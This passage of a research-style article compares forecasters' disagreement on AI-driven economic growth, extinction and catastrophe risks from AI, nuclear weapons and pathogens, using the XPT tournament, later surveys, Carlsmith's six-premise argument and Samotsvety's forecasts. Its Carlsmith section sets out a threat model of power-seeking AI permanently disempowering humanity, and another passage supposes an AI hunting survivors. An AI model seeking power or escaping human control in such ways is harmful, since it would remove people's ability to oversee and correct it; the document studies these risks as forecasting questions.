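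Some of this is because higher growth rates leave more room for differences in percentage points. The economists' upper quartile is about 1.5 times their lower quartile in both their ordinary forecasts and the rapid scenario, so their relative disagreement doesn't increase. In the other groups, the ratio is higher in the rapid scenario. For superforecasters, it rises from 1.3 to 1.7 for the late 2020s and from 1.4 to 1.9 for the late 2040s.

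A second sample gives similar results. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, included a shorter version of the questions. Its 54 superforecasters had quartiles of 2.3% and 2.8% for growth in the late 2020s, and 2.6% and 4.0% under rapid AI. Its economists had quartiles of 2.3% and 3.0%, and 2.8% and 4.8% under rapid AI, so the ratio of their upper to lower quartile also rose, from 1.3 to 1.7. These economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% among economists in the main study. The two groups of economists therefore differed more about the chance of rapid AI than about growth under it, for which their medians were 3.0% and 3.3%.

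Real events can widen disagreement too. In the third quarter of 2019, the Philadelphia Fed panel's estimates of the natural rate of unemployment ran from 3.88% to 4.60%. A year later, during the pandemic, they ran from 3.50% to 6.00%. The range had more than tripled, but the median was still 4.10%. Some of the increase may be because a larger share of the panel was using the natural rate by then, and a larger group usually has more extreme members.

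Individual forecasters also become less certain under unfamiliar conditions. For growth in the late 2040s under the conditions they expected, the median economist gave a range of 0.4% to 5.0%, with a 10% chance of growth below it and a 10% chance of growth above it. Under rapid AI, the range widened to 1.0–7.0%. The superforecasters' range widened from 1.0–5.0% to 1.0–7.0%. In both groups, these ranges are much wider than the distance between the quartiles of people's best guesses, so the spread of best guesses alone badly understates how uncertain growth is.

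### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

An economist who expects 5% growth and one who expects 2% might disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement is about AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total variance of the forecasts into four parts: each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen, each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and disagreement between forecasters about that growth.

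The first part is each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario, and the second is disagreement between people about that growth. The third is each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, which matters more when growth differs widely between scenarios. The fourth is disagreement about how likely the scenarios are. To measure it, the researchers in effect give everyone the same growth forecast for each scenario and let only the probabilities differ.

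Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Their disagreement about the scenario's probability accounts for 11% of the total variance, while their disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 3%. This is the kind of result we would expect if Cunningham is right.

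The real respondents showed the opposite pattern. The table gives each part as a percentage of the total variance in GDP growth forecasts.

| Group and period | Own uncertainty, growth within scenario | Disagreement, growth within scenario | Own uncertainty, which scenario | Disagreement, which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 83.1 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 78.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
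| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 79.7 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 65.1 | 31.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| General public, 2025–2029 | 75.5 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| General public, 2045–2049 | 66.4 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

For economists, disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for 16% of the variance in the earlier period and 19% in the later one. The two parts that concern which scenario will happen together account for only about 5%.

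Disagreement about the pace of AI contributes so little because most respondents expect even rapid AI to raise growth only modestly. The middle half of superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 5% to 15% chance. Their median growth forecast for the late 2020s is 3.7% in that scenario and 2.2% to 2.6% in the other two. Raising the chance of rapid AI from 5% to 15% therefore adds only about 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. The same increase would add nearly three points for someone who expected rapid AI to bring 30% growth.

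One weakness of this method is that the researchers did not ask for full ranges in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they had to treat the two as one. Any disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate is therefore counted as disagreement about economic effects. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. The economists' median growth forecasts for the late 2020s are 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60% lowers expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. This is well below the 0.7 points between the economists' upper and lower quartiles in the slow scenario alone, so the main conclusion probably holds for the 2020s.

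This finding is less secure for the 2040s. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and two people who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different progress over the following twenty years. The method counts that difference as disagreement about the economy. The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10%, which makes the AI experts look more united than they are, since a quarter of them gave a best guess of at least 10% for the late 2040s under rapid AI. They also dropped some people whose answers were inconsistent, including 17% of superforecasters for the late 2020s and about 40% of the public for both periods.

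Growth is also one of the less divisive topics in the survey. In the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 (the share of adults who work or are looking for work), disagreement between experts about the same scenario accounts for 62% of the variance, while each expert's own uncertainty within a scenario accounts for only 34%. Many of them are fairly confident in forecasts that contradict each other. The share of variance from this kind of disagreement is 40% among economists and 25% among superforecasters. Skilled forecasters can therefore disagree sharply about an ordinary economic statistic, even one with decades of data, when they have to imagine how AI might change it.

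### Rare booms

These figures can't be compared directly with a probability of extinction, because they mostly describe the middle of people's forecasts. The closest match in the data is the growth rate that each person gives only a 10% chance of exceeding. For the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, a quarter of superforecasters put this rate at 5.0% or less, and another quarter put it at 11.9% or more. These quartiles are 6.9 percentage points apart, compared with 2.4 for the superforecasters' best guesses. Economists' quartiles are also further apart for this rate (5.0 points) than for their best guesses (1.5 points).

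Two superforecasters can both expect 2.5% growth in the late 2040s, without assuming any scenario, and still disagree widely about the chance of a boom. For example, one might give a 10% chance that growth will exceed 3.9%, and the other a 10% chance that it will exceed 7.0%. These thresholds are the actual quartiles of the group's answers. If both forecasts follow a bell curve, which Karger and colleagues fitted to growth forecasts, the first person gives growth above 8% a chance of about 1 in 4 million and the second about 6%, a difference of a factor of about 245,000. A curve with fatter tails would make that factor much smaller, and three percentiles per person are too few to show which curve a forecaster has in mind.

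## How far apart were forecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament?

Participants in the XPT gave their probabilities of catastrophe and extinction directly, so their forecasts can be compared without estimating each person's full probability distribution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' median is about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. Members of the same group differed by much more, in some cases by a factor of billions.

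### How the tournament worked

FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some write-ups reverse these numbers, including Hadshar and FRI's account of the AI forecasts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, 14 in biology and a similar number in nuclear weapons, and another 15 studied existential risk in general.

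The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage FRI combined the two groups into mixed teams, and in the fourth everyone could revise their forecasts one last time. Each team kept a shared document with the best arguments for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points on which its members still disagreed.

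The forecasters also answered questions about topics other than extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, who recalled that there were 59 questions and that each person had to concentrate on at least 15. He thought this spread the debate too thinly.

FRI paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends this method for existential risks. Someone who guessed that the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.5% scored better than someone who guessed 5%, regardless of what either of them believed about the risk. FRI also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

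The XPT defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so a few survivors on a remote island would still have counted as extinction. The standard for catastrophe was also demanding, because the deaths had to occur within five years. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that even the Black Death might not have qualified, because it killed about a fifth of the world's population but took decades to do so.

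### Medians by cause

The table gives each group's median probability by 2100, in per cent. The AI figures are from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* For these causes, "experts" means specialists in the subject.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
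|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9.05 | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| AI | 2.13 | 12 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.55 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 | 3 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0018 | 0.01 |
| Other natural causes | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0043 | – |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians were proportionally closest on catastrophe from natural pathogens, the only forecast here where the experts' median was lower. They were proportionally furthest apart on extinction from engineered pathogens, where the experts' median was 100 times the superforecasters'. In percentage points, the largest gaps were on AI, at ten points for catastrophe and 2.6 for extinction.

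The pathogen figures are less reliable than the others. FRI's funders worried that debating how a pathogen could kill billions might produce dangerous ideas, so FRI kept these questions out of the main tournament and asked them in surveys before and after it. Only seven biology experts completed the second survey, which provided the figures above, so one or two different respondents could easily have changed the experts' medians.

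The median forecasts for single causes don't add up to the medians for all causes together. The superforecasters' extinction medians, for example, sum to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. FRI asked about the total separately, and medians need not add up even when each person's answers do. Some forecasters may also have had other causes in mind.

### From catastrophe to extinction

People can disagree about extinction because they disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen, or about whether anyone would survive it. Dividing a group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives an estimate of how likely its members think extinction is if a catastrophe happens. The estimate is rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

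| Cause | Catastrophe: experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | Extinction as a share of catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction as a share of catastrophe, experts | Experts' share ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2.0 | 1.9% | 6.9% | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 1.3% | 33% | 27 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85 | 0.18% | 1.2% | 6.5 |

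On AI, the two groups disagree mainly about whether it will kill a tenth of humanity. They nearly agree on how likely such a catastrophe would be to go on to kill almost everyone, and both put that probability far higher than superforecasters do for catastrophes with any other cause. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

On nuclear weapons and pathogens, the groups disagree more about survival. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks differing views on nuclear winter may explain this for nuclear war. Some participants believed that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could cool the climate enough to cause a catastrophe, while others doubted that even a global war would cause a nuclear winter.

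The biology experts' 1% forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens is hard to reconcile with their other answers. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, whereas the superforecasters' medians for attacks by states and by other groups add up to about 0.19. The experts also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes, though they expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths (3.4, compared with the superforecasters' 2). Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall risk estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of routes that FRI didn't ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

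### Does a historical record bring forecasters together?

*The Extinction Tournament* argues that the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, such as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed, it argues, only about things that had never happened.

Epidemics are a closer test because records of them go back centuries. The XPT asked for the chance that, by 2100, a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63% and the biology experts' was 8.14%. Both groups thought medicine and other technology had made such epidemics rarer, but the superforecasters' median implies about a seventh of the historical rate and the experts' about a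 third. For engineered pathogens, which have no comparable record, the medians were 4% and 10.25%. The experts' median was 2.2 times the superforecasters' for natural pathogens and 2.6 times for engineered ones, so the gap was only a little narrower where forecasters had centuries of data.

The groups' median forecasts for nuclear catastrophe differed only by a factor of two, although no such catastrophe has ever happened and participants disagreed about the base rate. Most put it at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. Others counted every hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

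Some of those who chose zero used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have not happened yet. If the annual risk had been above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting through n years without the event. For 77 years the limit is 3.9% a year, which would mean a 95% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100. That is too high a limit to help anyone choose between forecasts of 4% and 8% by that date.

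Disagreement depends more clearly on how bad the event is. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030, and the nuclear experts gave 4.5%. For a nuclear catastrophe by the same date, the medians were 0.5% and 1%, and for extinction they were 0.001% and 0.02%. The ratio of the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' rises from 1.1 to 2 to 20. Only four nuclear experts answered the question about 1,000 deaths, but 13 answered the other two. A historical record probably still reduces disagreement, since AI has the shortest one and the widest gap on catastrophe.

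### Why 2030 and 2100 give opposite answers

Whether forecasters disagree more about the near future or the distant future depends on the scale used to measure disagreement. The table gives median forecasts in per cent for three dates.

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |
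| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.074 |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5 | 1.83 | 4 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 1 | 3.4 | 8 |

The experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Although the ratio fell, the gap between the medians grew from 0.02 percentage points to 1.07 and then 2.62.

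The difference in percentage points grows for later dates because there is more time for the event to happen. The ratio between the groups' medians shrinks because they also disagree about timing. The superforecasters' median for 2030 is 1/3,800 of their median for 2100, while the AI experts' is 1/150. If each group thought the risk was the same every year, both fractions would be about a tenth and the ratio between the groups would hardly change.

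A hypothetical example shows how much timing can matter. Forecaster A expects dangerously powerful AI around 2050 and thinks it has a 3% chance of causing extinction as soon as it arrives. Forecaster B expects it around 2065 and gives it a 0.4% chance. Both use a bell curve for the arrival date, with a standard deviation of 12 years. A's estimate of extinction is then about 200 times B's for 2030, 35 times for 2050 and 7.5 times for 2100. These ratios are close to those from the tournament. A 15-year disagreement about when a technology will arrive can therefore increase the ratio between two forecasts from 7.5 to about 200.

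The medians for nuclear catastrophe differ by about a factor of two at every date, which fits this explanation because nuclear weapons already exist. But the ratio for nuclear extinction falls from 20 to 7, so arrival dates can't be the only reason. People may also pick round numbers such as 1 in 100,000 when a chance seems negligible, which would turn small differences in what feels negligible into large ratios.

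After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree, would arrive by 2070. With this assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Without it, the same superforecasters had said 0.225% and the experts who answered had said 2%. For extinction by 2200, with the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median for 2100 was therefore about 9 times the superforecasters' without the assumption and 6 times with it, and their median for 2200 was about 2.3 times as high. Much of the disagreement seems to be about when AI might cause extinction, though only 23 AI experts answered and this later survey did not define extinction.

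### Spread inside the groups

Individual answers were much further apart than the medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. That ratio depends on two people, and some extreme answers look careless. One participant gave natural causes other than pathogens about a 50% chance of ending humanity by 2100, but our species would hardly have survived for 300,000 years if it had faced that risk every eight decades.

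Percentiles are a better measure of how far apart the forecasters were. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) calculates them from the raw data for all participants, leaving out answers of exactly zero. Its annual risks are converted here into chances of extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Answers | Zeros | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
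| All causes | 157 | 5 | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% | 49,000 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 37% | 390,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 5,600 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 159 | 9 | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% | 66,000 |

Forecasters disagreed most about the risk from AI and least about the risk from nuclear weapons. Disagreement about natural causes fell in between, even though geologists can date past impacts and eruptions, which is further evidence that a long record doesn't guarantee agreement.

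Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI and eight of the ten for nuclear weapons. Grilo supposes they meant the risk was astronomically low. Taken literally, a zero is infinitely far from every other answer on the odds scale, and no evidence could change it.

The AI experts were less scattered on AI extinction by 2100. Apart from two outliers, their estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The 15 general existential risk experts agreed most, but even they differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Within these groups, estimates for 2030 were even more spread out on a logarithmic scale, with the AI experts' estimates spanning about ten orders of magnitude. One superforecaster initially put the chance of AI extinction by the end of 2030 at 21.9%, 219,000 times the superforecasters' final median.

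Group membership therefore does little to predict someone's estimate. If the base-10 logarithms of the AI estimates followed a bell curve, Grilo's percentiles would imply a standard deviation of 1.7, a factor of 50. If the two groups were the same size and everyone gave their group's median, 0.38% or 3%, the standard deviation would be only 0.45. On these assumptions, the gap between the groups accounts for 7% of the variance (0.45²/1.7²), compared with 15% for nuclear extinction. These shares are approximate because the real answers don't follow a bell curve. Economists and superforecasters also differed less from each other than from their own colleagues on growth in the late 2020s, but those quartiles were only about a percentage point apart.

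### High on one risk, high on the others

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Different views of how AI systems will behave can't fully explain this pattern. Participants may also differ in something more general, such as how fragile they think civilisation is or how they estimate the chance of unprecedented events. Part of the link could be causal, since someone who expects powerful AI may also expect it to make other weapons more dangerous.

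The correlation makes people disagree more about the total risk. Suppose that, for each of two dangers, half of a group estimates the risk at 1% and half at 5%. If the answers are unrelated, a quarter of the group will have a total of about 2%, half will be near 6% and a quarter near 10%. If the same people are high on both, half will be near 2% and half near 10%.

The groups disagreed much less about priorities. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. AI again received the most, except from superforecasters at the end of the tournament, who gave more to preventing nuclear catastrophe.

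### How far the forecasts moved

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The AI and nuclear medians above come from the final stage, so they show the disagreement that remained after the debate.

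Forecasts of extinction from pathogens moved more between the two surveys. Both groups' medians for natural pathogens fell by about a factor of ten. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median also fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the groups ended further apart. Williams found the same changes among people who completed both surveys, so dropouts did not cause them. The teams had debated questions about milder pathogen outcomes, but not the extinction questions.

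In May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a few of the participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts. Most did not, according to *The Extinction Tournament*. Short-run results have not settled the disagreement either, since FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

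## Do other studies of catastrophic risk find the same spread?

Other studies of nuclear war and AI also find very large differences between forecasters of the same kind. Their findings on the gap between superforecasters and experts are less consistent. That gap was wider in a 2024 study of nuclear war than in the XPT, but on AI, a team with a strong forecasting record gave higher estimates than the XPT's AI experts did.

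### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far, carried out in 2024 by FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The researchers asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Members of the public answered a shorter version. The table gives forecasts in per cent.

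| Group | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Upper ÷ lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 1 | 5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 0.15 | 1 | 2.3 | 15 |
| General public | 401 | 1 | 10 | 35 | 35 |

The experts' median is five times the superforecasters', compared with twice for nuclear catastrophe in the XPT. But the groups overlap, since a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, which is no higher than the superforecasters' median. As in the XPT, people differed more from others in their own group than the two groups differed from each other. The experts' upper and lower quartiles are 17.5 percentage points apart, compared with about two for the superforecasters, but the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower is almost the same in both groups.

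The superforecasters' median is surprisingly low given the definition of the event. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths, so every nuclear catastrophe it counted would also count here, along with many smaller wars, and the estimated risk per year should be higher than in the XPT. The experts' median implies about 0.25% a year, twice the 0.12% implied by the XPT experts' forecast for 2050. But the superforecasters' median implies about 0.05% a year, slightly less than the 0.06% in the XPT. Perhaps the two samples held different views, or superforecasters became less worried about nuclear war between 2022 and 2024. They may also have paid little attention to the death threshold.

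General beliefs about nuclear weapons don't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. Williams and colleagues asked participants whether deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, whether total disarmament is desirable and whether nuclear energy helps weapons spread. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of these questions. Experts who thought deterrence was fragile tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, and superforecasters who thought so tended to give lower ones, but neither pattern was statistically significant.

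The superforecasters also understood what the experts believed, and predicted the experts' median forecast for nuclear catastrophe better than the experts themselves did. The evidence is mixed on whether the most worried experts misjudge their colleagues' views. The third of experts who predicted that median worst gave a median estimate of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best third. But the experts who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts for events before 2030 generally gave higher estimates of catastrophe.

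*Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a Harvard Kennedy School talk announcement, gives the same medians of 5% and 1%. It appears to describe the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

Earlier surveys asked about different events, which makes them hard to compare. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. The median among 23 non-experts was 30%, so specialists and others don't always differ, though nobody had picked these non-experts for their accuracy. In 2005, 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. That is about three times the annual rate implied by the 1997 experts' median. No attack came, which is consistent with a 20% chance.

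### The same people on wars and detonations

Williams and colleagues also asked their participants about less extreme events before 2030, so we can compare the same people's disagreement about these events and about catastrophe. In the table, conflict means more than 500 deaths in fighting between the two sides in a calendar year. An inadvertent detonation is one by a country that wrongly believes it is under attack, and an accidental detonation is one that happens without any order from leaders. Of the last three columns, the first gives the odds ratio between the two groups' medians, and the other two give the odds ratio between the upper and lower quartiles within each group.

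| Event | Experts' median (%) | Superforecasters' median (%) | Experts ÷ superforecasters | Spread, experts | Spread, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25 | 30 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25 | 19 | 1.4 | 7 | 11 |
| India–Pakistan conflict | 20 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 19 | 8 |
| Conflict between Russia and a NATO member other than the US | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 17 | 15 |
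| Russia–US conflict | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 111 | 20 |
| Inadvertent nuclear detonation | 1.3 | 0.1 | 13 | 111 | 50 |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1,100 | 30 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 22 | 16 |

Within both groups, participants disagreed much more about accidental detonations than about nuclear catastrophe, and the experts disagreed only slightly more about catastrophe than about an India–Pakistan conflict. An accidental detonation need not kill many people, and the median participant said it would not change their estimate of catastrophe. Large ratios therefore don't require an enormous death toll, and they seem to go with events that forecasters consider very unlikely. However, the catastrophe question has a later deadline than the others, which probably narrows its spread, as later deadlines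 did for AI extinction in the XPT.

The superforecasters didn't always give lower estimates. Their median estimate of the chance that a state other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030 was 5%, compared with 1% for the experts.

Participants also estimated how much each event would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would multiply the risk by 2.3, and the median superforecaster said 1.9. Applied to the groups' median risk estimates of 5% and 1%, these multipliers imply an 11.5% chance of nuclear catastrophe after an invasion for the experts and 1.9% for the superforecasters. The groups nearly agree on how likely an invasion is and how much it would multiply the risk, but they differ by a factor of six on the chance that nuclear weapons would then kill 10 million people. These figures are rough, because they combine medians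 from different people and only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters supplied multipliers for Taiwan.

The groups were also close on policy. Both ranked a secure crisis communications network among nuclear-armed states as the best use of new funding. The median expert thought the network and five other policies would together halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. But because the groups started from different estimates of the risk, the median reduction was 2 percentage points for the experts and 0.3 for the superforecasters.

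Even forecasters with excellent records can be much further apart on a narrower question. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight such forecasters estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of four million. The event required several unlikely steps, and small disagreements about each could produce a very large disagreement about the result.

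### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks its argument into six premises, so it shows where forecasters part ways. Each premise concerns the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. **Timelines.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their strategic situation.
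2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment.** This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
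6. **Catastrophe.** The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Good Judgment Inc. asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. Twenty-one first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team. Other superforecasters also joined, and everyone could make final changes in May 2023. Carlsmith compares the resulting medians with his own estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last two columns of the table show the running product of the premises' probabilities. All figures are in per cent.

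| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, all premises so far | Superforecasters, all premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 90 | 52 | 72 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 58 | 21 | 42 |
| High-impact failures | 65 | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 40 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it twice as likely that the world would be able to build such systems, would have reason to, and would find it hard to make them safe. Their estimates of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster were still close, at 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. They disagreed much more about whether such a disaster would grow until humanity permanently lost control, which Carlsmith thought eight times as likely as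 the superforecasters did. In the XPT, by contrast, the AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all.

They also disagreed about the last premise, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. Someone who thinks AI systems might run the world well could expect humans to lose power and still not call it a catastrophe. So part of the gap in estimates of existential risk comes from different values.

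The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that all six premises are true was 1%, although multiplying their medians for the individual premises gives 0.2%. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about five times their 1%, the same ratio as between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the 2024 nuclear study.

The individual superforecasters were much further apart. Working alone, 18 of the 21 gave a single number for the overall risk, ranging from effectively zero to 15%. The middle half lay between about 0.1% and 5%, a factor of 50. The ten whom Good Judgment had classified as AI experts gave both the three lowest estimates and the highest, so knowing more about AI did not bring them together. The probabilities that the forecaster who said 15% had given for the six premises multiply to only 0.4%, so even one person's estimate could depend heavily on the method.

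Twelve other reviewers of the report, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The middle half of their estimates ran from about 0.45% to 21%, a factor of 47, which is almost the same spread as among the superforecasters. Their median was about 3%, roughly nine times the 0.3% the superforecasters gave when working alone. This ratio is close to the XPT's for AI extinction, though these reviewers were not a representative sample of any profession.

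Forecasters can disagree widely about risk even when they agree closely about the pace of technology. Two of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad, gave 77% and 75% chances that the systems Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070. But Kokotajlo put alignment difficulty at 75% and disempowerment at 95%, while Thorstad put them at 0.1% and 0.5%. Their overall estimates, 65% and 0.00002%, differ by a factor of more than three million.

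### A strong record and a high estimate

The forecasting team Samotsvety shows that skilled forecasters do not always give low estimates, although superforecasters usually give lower ones than experts. Its founders had competed together on the forecasting site INFER, and they mostly recruited people with very strong records on Good Judgment Open and similar sites. A few members are also superforecasters. In September 2022, the team published 11 members' forecasts about AI (Samotsvety, 2022). It combined them by dropping the highest and lowest answer to each question and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

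The team calculated a separate figure for the five members who, before joining, had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. The table gives both results and the range across all 11 people, all in per cent.

| Question | All 11 | The five less involved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25 | 14 | 3–91.5 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38 | 23 | 4–98 |
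| AGI within 20 years | 32 | 26 | 10–70 |
| AGI by 2100 | 73 | 77 | 45–80 |

The takeover question assumes that no other catastrophe happens before advanced AI arrives. Even the lowest answer, 3%, equals the XPT AI experts' median for extinction by 2100, though a takeover could leave many people alive. The odds implied by the highest answer are about 350 times those implied by the lowest. For AGI within 20 years, that ratio is 21, so the same 11 people disagreed much more about the danger of AI than about whether AGI would arrive soon.

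Machine-learning researchers gave lower estimates than Samotsvety. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence, if it arrived, would have an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. But 48% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

In several of the studies, participants estimated the risk assuming that AGI or something like it arrives, which makes those results easier to compare.

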